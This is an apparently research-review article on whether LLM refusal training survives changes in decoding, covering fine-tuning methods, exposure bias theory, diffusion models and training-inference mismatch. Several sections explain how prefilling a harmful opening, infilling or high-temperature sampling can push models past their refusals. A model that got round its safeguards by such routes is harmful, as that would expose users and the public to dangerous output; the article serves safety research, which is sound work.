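# Does safety fine-tuning hold when a model generates text differently from how it was trained?

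## How refusal is trained and how text is generated

Large language models refuse most harmful requests because their developers trained them to, in a stage called safety fine-tuning. This stage follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. Safety fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) until a request for help with a weapon, for example, tends to produce an apology instead of instructions. A decoding procedure is the rule that turns the model's token probabilities into text. Whoever operates the model can choose a different procedure from the one its developers trained and tested with. Testing is needed to find out whether the model still refuses after such a change, and the results differ a good deal between procedures.

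Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, which in a current model may hold some 260,000 entries. Given a text so far, the model assigns each entry a probability of coming next. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time from left to right, so the probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Every factor depends on the prompt and the reply so far. So when people say that a model refuses a request, they mean only that it gives high probability to a word like "Sorry" at the start of its reply, and then to words that continue the apology. Safety training affects the model's predictions after other partial replies only to the extent that training included something similar or the model generalizes to them.

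### Three forms of safety fine-tuning

The simplest way to train refusal is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and train the model to give each token of the refusal a higher probability, given the prompt and the refusal's earlier tokens. With a thirty-token refusal, the model is trained to predict the next token from thirty partial replies, ranging from an empty reply to the refusal missing only its last token. Each partial reply is the start of a good refusal, usually written by a person or another model.

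*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the training recipe of the open model family Olmo 3, reports about 2.1 million supervised examples. Of these, 49,965 come from WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised harmful prompts mixed with harmless ones, and 10,957 come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with.

Reinforcement learning (RL) from feedback works on replies that the model itself wrote. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score replies from those comparisons, and training then maximizes

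E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( πθ ‖ πref )

Here r is the score, πθ is the model being trained, and πref is the model it started from. The KL term measures how far πθ has drifted from πref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The partial texts are the openings of the model's own replies, generated under the training run's sampling settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Olmo 3 models, lists these settings as temperature 1.0 with the full vocabulary available.

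Many current RL methods sample a group of replies to each prompt and reward each reply relative to the group's average. In *Olmo 3*, the training signal is the reward minus the group mean, so it is zero if every reply earns the same reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety run on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote eight replies to each harmful WildJailbreak prompt, and the developers removed every prompt whose replies were all safe or all unsafe. The model therefore learns nothing more from a prompt it refuses all eight times at the training temperature, even if an unusual generation setting would produce a different reply.

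The opposite case, a model that never refuses a prompt, provides just as little to learn from. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) address this problem by adding a safety instruction to the prompt during training, so that the model produces some safe replies, and removing the instruction for the test.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and, in its basic form, without sampling during training. It takes a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and minimizes

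−E( log σ( β · log( πθ(y⁺|x) / πref(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( πθ(y⁻|x) / πref(y⁻|x) ) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The effect is to raise the probability of the preferred reply and lower that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO thus trains on openings of both replies. For a harmful prompt the rejected reply is normally the compliant one, so half-written harmful text does occur in the data. But at those points the loss only pushes down the token that came next. It contains no example of a refusal that starts from there.

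Developers differ in which model they use to write the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both replies from the model that training starts from. Olmo 3's developers took both replies from other models for a large part of their data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred reply and the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The safety recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) stays closer to the model's own text. The model in training writes three answers to each harmful prompt at temperature 0.8, plus one refusal under a system instruction that makes it refuse.

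The Olmo 3 checkpoints, which the developers released stage by stage, show how much each stage contributes to refusal. Latif and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The pretrained model gave an unsafe final answer to 39.0% of them. After SFT, the ordinary chat branch did so for 3.0%. DPO raised the rate, RL lowered it again, and the finished model's rate was 3.9%. The RL stage probably did not target refusal, since the prompt sets that *Olmo 3* lists for it cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. The models in this family therefore learned to refuse almost entirely by continuing partial texts that others wrote. The gap between training on others' texts and continuing one's own is called exposure bias. These results cover only one model family, with one sampled reply per prompt, and a developer who includes safety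 prompts in RL may well get a different balance.

In all three forms, the data includes very few replies that begin to comply, or already contain harmful sentences, and then break off. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) object in *A2D* that the usual methods for diffusion models supervise refusals as whole responses, so a model can learn to open with an apology without learning to stop in the middle of something harmful. Researchers use the term "shallow alignment" when training has changed mainly the first few tokens of a reply.

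### Decoding procedures

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same reply each time unless small numerical differences between machines change the result.

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature T controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, one that opens a refusal with probability 0.9 and one that opens an answer with probability 0.1. At T = 2, the nine-to-one odds of a refusal fall to three to one, so a quarter of replies start by answering. At T = 0.5, the odds rise to 81 to one. Operators often combine temperature with truncation rules that discard improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities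 add up to at least p. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that all of these methods amount to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. Greedy decoding does too, since it sets every probability except the largest to zero.

Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose several tokens, then having the large target model compute its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the procedure always keeps the token when p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the output has exactly the same distribution as the target model alone would produce,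 whichever draft model is used. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that when the target model decodes greedily, a draft token is kept only if it matches the target model's choice.

Infilling is generating the missing part of a text when the parts around it are already fixed. Coding assistants use it to complete the inside of a function. An autoregressive model can learn to infill from rearranged training data. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut documents at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, then moved the middle to the end and added tokens marking each piece. They did this to half of the documents and found no loss in ordinary left-to-right ability. To infill, the model receives the prefix and suffix in the prompt and writes the middle until it produces an end marker.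 It still writes from left to right, but it can use the text that comes after the gap. Prefilling is a simpler, related method in which someone fixes the start of the reply and the model continues from there.

Masked diffusion gives up the left-to-right order. The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch. A training step takes a text x₀, draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t. The model receives the damaged text xₜ and predicts what stood behind the masks. The loss is

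L(θ) = −E( (1/t) · Σ log pθ(x₀ⁱ | xₜ) )

with the sum running over the masked positions i only. Heavily masked texts contribute more terms to the sum, and the factor 1/t evens this out. Nie and colleagues cite a proof that the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the quantity that autoregressive training minimizes directly, which is why a model trained this way can generate text and not merely patch holes. For fine-tuning they leave the prompt intact and mask only the reply. LLaDA went through this supervised stage on 4.5 million prompt–reply pairs and had no RL.

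Generation runs the process backwards:

1. Fill the whole reply, at a length chosen beforehand, with masks.
2. Predict a token for every masked position at once.
3. Keep some of the predictions and return the others to the masked state.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no mask remains.

One pass through steps 2 and 3 is a denoising step. With four denoising steps, a quarter of the reply is filled in after the first, half after the second, and so on. In theory the predictions to keep should be chosen at random, but Nie and colleagues also use low-confidence remasking, which keeps the tokens with the highest probability and masks the others again. Later steps treat the kept tokens as given. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Token Positions* that the order in which a model fixes tokens can therefore differ from their order in the reply, which matters for safety research. An autoregressive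 model always writes the first word first, whereas a diffusion model may fix a word near the end of the reply while the opening is still masked.

Masked training covers a far greater variety of partial texts than left-to-right training does. Nie and colleagues note that their loss is equivalent to an autoregressive loss averaged over all possible orders of writing, so the model trains on replies with words missing anywhere. This variety may not make refusals sturdier, though, because when the training reply is a refusal, all the visible words come from that refusal. As in left-to-right training, these examples never include a half-written harmful answer.

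Block-by-block diffusion is a compromise between autoregressive generation and plain diffusion. In *Block Diffusion*, Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) divide the text into blocks and generate them from left to right, using diffusion inside each block and all finished blocks as context. Their training objective is equivalent in expectation to the autoregressive one when each block is one token long, and the method becomes plain diffusion when a single block covers the whole text. The fine-tuned LLaDA can also generate text in blocks, with no change to its weights.

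Google's DiffusionGemma, an open model with 25.2 billion parameters, also generates text block by block. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each block starts as 256 random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks, and takes up to 48 denoising steps, with an average of about 12. Tokens can change only until their block is complete. In masked diffusion, a word can't change once it has replaced its mask, and Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives this as the reason for the different design. The developers made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and the finished weights can still generate text from left to right with only a small loss in quality. The same weights can therefore answer a harmful prompt using either method.

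### Three groups of procedures

Each procedure's effect on refusal depends on how it alters the probabilities and partial texts that safety training worked on. The procedures fall into three groups on this basis.

| Procedure | Probabilities in use | Partial texts the model continues | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | The target model's own | Same as in ordinary decoding | Distribution unchanged |
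| Greedy decoding | All weight on the top token | The model's own reply, along a single path | Same probabilities, reweighted |
| Temperature and truncation | Flatter, sharper or cut off | The model's own reply, along likely and unlikely paths | Same probabilities, reweighted |
| Prefilling | The model's own | An opening that someone else fixed | Partial texts absent from safety training |
| Infilling | The model's own | Fixed text on both sides of a gap | Partial texts absent from safety training |
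| Masked diffusion | One prediction per masked position | A reply with holes anywhere | Partial texts absent from safety training |
| Block-by-block diffusion | One prediction per open position in the block | Finished blocks and an unfinished one | Partial texts absent from safety training |

A method belongs in the unchanged group if a proof supports it, and the proof holds only if the software follows the rule exactly. If an operator relaxes the acceptance test to gain speed, the draft model starts to influence the output and the proof no longer applies. Different programs that run the same weights are also meant to belong in this group, since they are supposed to compute identical probabilities.

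The reweighting group has a less clear boundary. Temperature doesn't change the model's raw predictions, but each token drawn becomes part of the partial text used for the next prediction. One unlikely token at the start can therefore lead to partial replies that rarely or never came up in training. Rules that force a reply into a fixed format, such as a bare yes or no, also start out in this group because they set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescale the rest.

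LLaDA learned from partly masked replies and generates from them too, so diffusion is not in itself a mismatch between training and use. It belongs in the last group because an ordinary refusal set contains no replies with harmful words already in place, and a reply can get into that state during generation or because someone put the words there. Prefilling belongs in the group for the same reason. Adding such examples to safety training moves the procedure out of the group, and several of the repairs that researchers have tried do this.

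### Measuring refusal

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that receive a reply judged unsafe. Despite the name, researchers also report ASR for harmful requests that use no trick. The judge is nearly always another model. Wang and colleagues use Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) take the majority vote of three classifiers.

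The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses. It and the ASR need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither unsafe nor refusals. A model at very high temperature may produce gibberish, for example, or a model may answer a harmful prompt with something evasive and useless. Latif and colleagues similarly warn that a reply that ends before it reaches an answer should not count as a successful refusal. On harmless prompts, the refusal rate measures over-refusal, which is a fault, so a repair that drives ASR to zero by refusing everything is of little use.

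A handful of test sets recur in this literature:

- JailbreakBench has harmful requests and harmless counterparts, 200 prompts in the version that Howard and colleagues use.
- StrongREJECT consists of harmful instructions only.
- HarmBench is a set of harmful requests that its makers built for comparing automated attacks.
- SORRY-Bench and AILuminate are collections of unsafe requests, the latter with a grading scheme from Excellent to Poor.
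- WildJailbreak has a training part and a separate evaluation part of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts.
- BeaverTails supplies harmful prompts for tests, and safe and unsafe replies for training.
- XSTest, with 450 prompts, checks for over-refusal through harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

Scores from different papers rarely match. Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.29% for the fine-tuned LLaDA on StrongREJECT, while Jeung and colleagues, using their own set-up, measured 14.6% for the same model on direct requests. Both figures could be correct. Latif and colleagues define an unsafe rate for a specific combination of model, judge, prompts and decoding settings, and changing any of these changes the rate.

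The informative comparisons change only how the text is generated. Here, safety fine-tuning generalizes to a decoding procedure if the same weights refuse the same prompts about as often under that procedure as under the usual one. Latif and colleagues found that the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers had a higher unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench than the ordinary version (7.6% against 3.9%), but the two versions had different training data, which could explain the gap. They also switched the reasoning mode on and off within each Qwen3 model, so the weights cannot explain the difference in that test. With reasoning on, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

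Comparisons of refusal rates have to allow for chance. On 200 prompts, an ASR of 5% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so a shift of one or two points on a small test set means little. Averages can also hide changes on individual prompts. A model might refuse 90 out of 100 prompts under each of two procedures but fail to refuse a different ten each time. Howard and colleagues avoid this by collecting the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding, then counting how many still get a coherent refusal when the same model samples at a higher temperature.

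## Exposure bias and what it predicts for refusal

Exposure bias is the gap between training a model on text written by others and having it continue text it generated itself. The theory was first developed for programs that drive and play games, and researchers later applied it to text. It quantifies how much harm a small error rate in training can cause when the model is used. It was not developed for refusal, and parts of it fit refusal badly.

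### Origins

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They worked on models that translate text, summarize text and caption images. At test time, such a model may produce a wrong word. That makes the partial text less like the training data, so the next word is more likely to be wrong as well.

Researchers had already found this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. If the expert is a good driver, most of the recordings show the car in the middle of the road, so the program learns little about getting back from the edge. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that mistakes compound in this setting, with a bound on the total error that grows with the square of the task's length.

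*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies the analysis to language models. It treats the partial text as the situation, the next token as the action, and whoever wrote the training text as the expert. It shows that, apart from a constant, the usual next-token loss is the same as the loss for copying an expert's recorded actions.

### How errors add up

Suppose a learner has to act T times and the expert never makes a mistake. Let eₜ be the probability that the learner makes a mistake at step t when the expert took every earlier step. Training measures this error. Let e be the average of eₜ over the T steps.

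If a mistake has no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes is a plain sum:

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = Te

In the worst case, a single mistake leaves the learner so lost that it gets every later step wrong too. The first mistake falls on step t with probability at most eₜ, since until then the learner has followed the expert's path. It spoils step t and everything after it, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up gives

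expected mistakes ≤ Σ eₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ eₜ = T²e

where the second inequality replaces each T − t + 1 with its largest possible value, T.

For a text of 100 tokens and an average error of 0.001, the two results are 0.1 and 10 expected mistakes. The worst case reaches 10 only if all the error is at the first step, with a 10% chance of a wrong first token that is then followed by 99 more wrong tokens. If every step carries the same risk of 0.001, the middle expression is 5.05.

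Growth of this kind does occur in simple tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e) + 1/2

which comes to about 4.7 for the same T and e. The formula fits a string of yes-or-no answers in which each slip reverses all the later answers until another slip reverses them back. The lower figure, Te, is less solid than it looks. It assumes that the learner does as well on its own text as on the expert's, and a learner that wanders into easier text could even do better.

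### Measurements in generated text

Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, complete 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens, up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia stood in for the expert. At each step, they measured how much the two models' next-token probabilities differed, both on human text and on GPT-2's own text. The excess error is the percentage by which the total difference on GPT-2's own text exceeds what it would be if errors did not accumulate. They repeated the test with several decoding procedures, including beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable.

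| Decoding procedure | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, five candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |

The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, as the theory allows, but it stayed far below the upper bound of T²e. At a length of several hundred tokens, T²e is several hundred times Te, and GPT-2's total was at most 1.7 times Te. The bound is only a rough guide here, because Ross and colleagues' theorem assumes a loss of at most 1 per step, and the distance that Arora and colleagues used has no upper limit.

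In the same study, perplexity, the standard test score for language models, tracked the per-step error on human text almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9997) but the error on GPT-2's own text poorly (0.40). A developer who checks how well a model predicts held-out refusals may likewise learn little about how it continues other partial replies. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applies the same excess-error measure to current models that process images as well as text and still finds exposure bias.

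In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had found less reason to worry about exposure bias. They reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a human-written opening than after one of its own. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia, gave it openings of both kinds, from 20 to 100 tokens long, and scored the next 20 tokens. Human openings improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the gain hardly changed with the length of the opening. Human raters saw a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the continuation fitted the opening.

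Heavier damage did lower quality, by about 10% when He and colleagues replaced 30% of the opening's tokens with random ones. But the loss shrank as the model wrote more text after the damaged opening. They call this self-recovery, and suspect that it offsets much of the harm from exposure bias.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues sampled from the full distribution or from the top 40 tokens, while the largest errors in the GPT-2 experiment came from greedy decoding and beam search. The results still disagree for plain sampling, which may be partly because the stand-in expert had seen more Wikipedia text than the model under test. He and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation of their method, which is that a model that ignored all previous words would pass their test easily because a bad opening could not affect it.

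The evidence is less reassuring for tasks with right and wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum of numbers over many turns, with all the numbers supplied in the prompt. They edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) discusses this result alongside earlier evidence that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

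Recovery therefore depends on what kind of output the model has to return to. The Wikipedia model returned to writing decent prose, which is what most of its training data looks like. In the arithmetic task, the wrong answers already in the context made another wrong answer a plausible continuation. A half-written harmful answer is closer to the arithmetic case, because the text so far is fluent and all of it makes further harmful text more likely.

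### Training on the learner's own states

The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. Instead of hoping that the learner stays on the expert's path, it collects examples of what to do elsewhere:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
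4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

The guarantee depends on how much a mistake adds to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Let u be the most that one mistake can add, and let e now be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. The learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most uTe. With T = 100, e = 0.001 and mistakes that take at most two steps to correct (u = 2), the bound is 0.2, compared with 10 before. If a mistake can't be corrected, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, and it outperformed earlier approaches on both games.

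The third step is the difficult one for text. Ranzato and colleagues note that computing the best next word after whatever a model has written so far is generally intractable. A common shortcut mixes the model's own words into the input but keeps the original text as the target. In their example, the original sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", so the shortcut trains it to write "walk" again.

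A stronger model can serve as the expert, but it also has trouble with unfamiliar text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that two large teacher models made less reliable predictions on text written by a student with 4 billion parameters, and that the problem grew as the text got longer.

Refusal should be an easier case. Stopping and declining is an acceptable continuation of any harmful text a model has begun, so a developer can supply that continuation without asking a teacher model. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) uses a similar shortcut in document search, where the list of correct documents provides the right label for every situation the model gets into. A developer who does use a teacher for refusals would need to check that the teacher doesn't continue the harmful text.

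On-policy reinforcement learning partly resembles DAgger, because it trains a model on replies the model has just written. *GRAFT* (2026) lists both as ways to reduce exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues' remedy was an early version of this approach for text. Their model began with ordinary training, then gradually switched to training on its own words, with a score for the finished text. With greedy decoding, it beat models trained in other ways on all three of their tasks. But a score for a whole reply gives much less information than a correct action at each step. If a harmful reply earns a low reward, the model still has to happen to produce a better continuation before training can reinforce it.

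The other limitation is that on-policy RL trains only on partial texts that the model itself writes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that on-policy learning can reinforce only behavior that the model already produces. In that study, this protected chat models with 7 billion parameters, which learned little or no harmful behavior in an environment where RL could teach it. Models of the same size without safety training learned a good deal. The same property makes it harder to repair refusal with RL. A model that refuses from its first word never writes half a harmful answer, so RL never trains it to stop halfway.

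*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) formalizes this for models that predict how an environment will change. Training on the model's own predictions reduces errors in the situations those predictions reach but does not change errors elsewhere. Even text treated as the model's own can differ slightly from what the model being trained would produce, because the program that generates replies and the one that computes the training update may assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

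Researchers debate whether ordinary training needs a remedy at all. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that copying an expert can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. The analysis assumes that the learner minimizes the logarithmic loss, as language models do, uses the same weights at every step, and can represent the expert. Under these assumptions, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the performance gap between learner and expert grows only linearly with length, and interactive methods like DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions. If the expert acts at random, as human writers in effect do, quadratic growth is possible again, though a condition similar to a small u removes it.

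With enough training examples, a model should therefore seldom depart from what it learned when it writes a refusal from an empty reply with its usual settings. But the guarantee covers only text the model produces by itself, not a partial reply that someone else has supplied and that the model would almost never have written.

### What carries over to refusal

The T² factor applies to the number of wrong tokens, so it affects how much harmful text follows a departure from the expert's refusal, but not the attack success rate (ASR), which counts unsafe replies. A reply with ninety harmful tokens counts the same as one with twenty. Even if every departure made the reply unsafe, ASR would be at most Te. With T = 100 and e = 0.001, that limit is 10%, and ASR would be 9.5% if the risk were the same and independent at every step.

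Even Te is a poor estimate, because most departures from the training text are harmless. A model that writes "I cannot" where the training text has "I can't" has made an imitation error but still refused. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the exact next token of a refusal before any safety training, and found it was around 0.5 once the refusal was under way. An error rate of 0.5 over 100 tokens makes Te equal to 50, which is useless as a bound on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1.

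The quantity that counts is the chance hₜ that a reply switches from refusing to complying at step t. If the model cannot switch back, the reply remains a refusal with probability

(1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − h_T)

A large risk at a single step is enough to lose the refusal. A model with h₁ = 0.1 and no later risk complies with 10% of requests, however well it predicts the rest of the apology. The bound also reached its full value of 10 in this case, where all of the error is at the first step and everything after it is lost. A model is at risk of this if its safety training changed mainly its first few tokens.

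Lyu and colleagues suggest why training might produce such models. A model tends to continue whatever kind of text it has begun, which they call "autoregressive consistency". They tested both base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Both models grew much more confident about the next token after the first few positions, in the refusals as well as the harmful answers. A base model can already continue an apology fairly well once it has begun, so safety training has less to correct at the later positions.

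They prove that if the model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, a change in the weights affects that prediction by less than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the model's raw scores can change. At ε = 0.01 this bound is about 0.14C, so later tokens would contribute little to training. But at the measured probabilities of around 0.5, the bound is C, which excludes nothing. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an ideal case. The measurements support only a weaker version of it.

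A model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier text also changes what counts as recovery. He et al. gave credit for continuations that read well, so a fluent continuation of a harmful answer would pass such a test, even though it is a failure of refusal. The same tendency keeps a model apologizing once it has started, so whether it helps or hurts refusal depends on which kind of text comes first.

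The T²e argument multiplies the chance that the model leaves the expert's path by the loss it incurs once off it. Good training keeps the product low by making that chance small. But if an operator or an attacker supplies the opening of a reply, or the text around a gap, the model is certain to be off the path. The result then depends entirely on how the model behaves there, which its error rate on ordinary refusals doesn't measure.

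The effect of randomness in the GPT-2 results does not carry over to refusal either. Greedy decoding gave GPT-2 more excess error than sampling did, because it led the model into loops of repeated text. But when a model gives its highest probability to refusing at every step, greedy decoding is the safest choice, and sampling introduces the risk that the model will comply. Predictions about temperature therefore have to be based on the probabilities of refusing and complying. Exposure bias matters only after the model has produced an unlikely token.

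### Five predictions

1. **Distribution-preserving procedures keep refusal.** If a procedure produces every reply with the same probability as before, the expected ASR is the same on any set of prompts. Single replies can differ by chance. A difference too large for chance would mean that the software does not follow the rule, or that the two tests were not alike. Weaknesses should persist as well, so a model that was easy to attack remains so.

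2. **Reweighting erodes refusal in line with the probability left on compliance.** In the earlier example, a model with nine-to-one odds of refusing at the first token started to comply in a quarter of its replies at temperature 2. With odds of 999 to 1, it would do so in only about 3%. Lower temperatures should help both models. They should harm a model that slightly prefers to comply, which would then do so nearly every time.

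3. **Unfamiliar partial texts cause the largest failures.** Unfamiliar here means absent from safety training, since pretraining may well have included plenty of harmful text. Strangeness alone should do limited damage, given how well He and colleagues' model coped with scrambled openings. The worst cases should be partial texts that read naturally and already commit the reply to complying, because consistency then works against refusal.

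4. **Training on those texts repairs what it covers.** This is DAgger's logic, with a refusal as the expert's answer. A model that learns to break off after harmful openings should do so after similar openings. It has no guarantee for harmful text in other positions, or for a procedure that produces partial texts of another kind. A fair test of a repair therefore has to include cases that its training data left out.

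5. **Revisable tokens allow recovery that permanent ones prevent.** When harmful words have to stay, even a perfect expert can only stop adding to them, and the words also continue to influence every later prediction. If a procedure can replace them, the expert could still turn the whole reply into a refusal, which in DAgger's terms means a smaller u. The model itself must still favor refusing at the positions it revises. Otherwise it will leave the harmful words in place, or even overwrite a refusal that it had already begun.

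## Training and serving engines that compute different probabilities

Two programs rarely give tokens exactly the same probabilities, even when they run the same weights, so a model could refuse more often under one than the other. Researchers have studied this discrepancy mostly in RL, where it can ruin a training run, and have tested its effect on refusal much less.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

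RL alternates between generating many replies with the model and computing gradients, which determine how to change the weights. The model generates a reply one token at a time, while the gradient step can process a whole finished reply at once. Developers therefore usually generate replies with an inference engine such as vLLM, which is built for fast generation, and compute gradients with a separate training engine such as FSDP. Inference engines also serve finished models.

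Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two fours first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. The two engines use different kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip, and different kernels add numbers in different orders. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) notes that even one kernel can give different results when the batch size (the number of texts processed together) changes, because it then divides up the work differently. In an example from Qwen3-8B, the two engines nearly agreed on most words of a sentence, but at one point the inference engine wrote "that" where the training engine gave the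 highest probability to a colon and a line break.

The discrepancies are larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, and this affects all later layers. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with an ordinary one, Qwen1.5-14B, at 6,000 positions each. The engines' log-probabilities differed by more than 0.5 for 9.87% of the tokens compared in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.003% in the ordinary one. On average, the engines chose different experts in 3.69 of the 24 layers. But even at positions where they chose the same experts in every layer, 4.51% of tokens differed by more than 0.5, so routing can't be the whole explanation.

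### How on-policy data become off-policy

Let q be the probability that the inference engine gave a token when it wrote it, and p the probability that the training engine gives the same token with the same weights. The mismatch ratio is

k = p / q

Training is on-policy only if k = 1 for every token. At a given prefix (the prompt plus the reply so far), on-policy training should average A(v)·s(v) over the tokens v with the probabilities p(v). Here A is the advantage, meaning how much better than average the reply turns out, and s is the gradient of log p(v). But the inference engine drew the tokens with probabilities q(v). The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each term by k:

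Σ q(v) · (p(v)/q(v)) · A(v) · s(v) = Σ p(v) · A(v) · s(v)

This corrects the choice of the next token at that prefix. It does not correct how often training sees the prefix, which depends on all the earlier tokens. To correct that as well, token t would need the additional weight

k₁ · k₂ · … · kₜ₋₁

After 500 tokens, this product is about 145 if every earlier ratio is 1.01, and below 0.01 if every ratio is 0.99. A few replies would then dominate the update, so many developers correct only token by token. This leaves the same distribution problem as in exposure bias, because the correction adjusts for how each token was chosen but not for which prefixes the model trains on.

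Even the ratio for a single token can cause trouble. Yu and colleagues write it as

k = p + (1 − p) · e^ε

where ε is the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give the token. At ε = 1, a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.02, while a token with p = 0.1 has a ratio of 2.5. In a mixture-of-experts model after RL, e^ε averaged 7.07 but its square averaged 9.2 million, so rare disagreements would make an exact correction very noisy. Yu and colleagues therefore cap k at a value that gets lower as the model becomes more confident in the token. After RL on school mathematics, Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 34.8% on five mathematics tests with this cap, 32.5% with the exact ratio and 31.0% without correction. The gain was smaller for the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 68.3% without correction to 69.9%.

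### Rounding error and stale weights

Many training systems save time by letting the inference engine continue with old weights while the trainer updates its own copy. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separate this source of error from rounding by having the trainer also score each token with the old weights:

log p − log q = (log p − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

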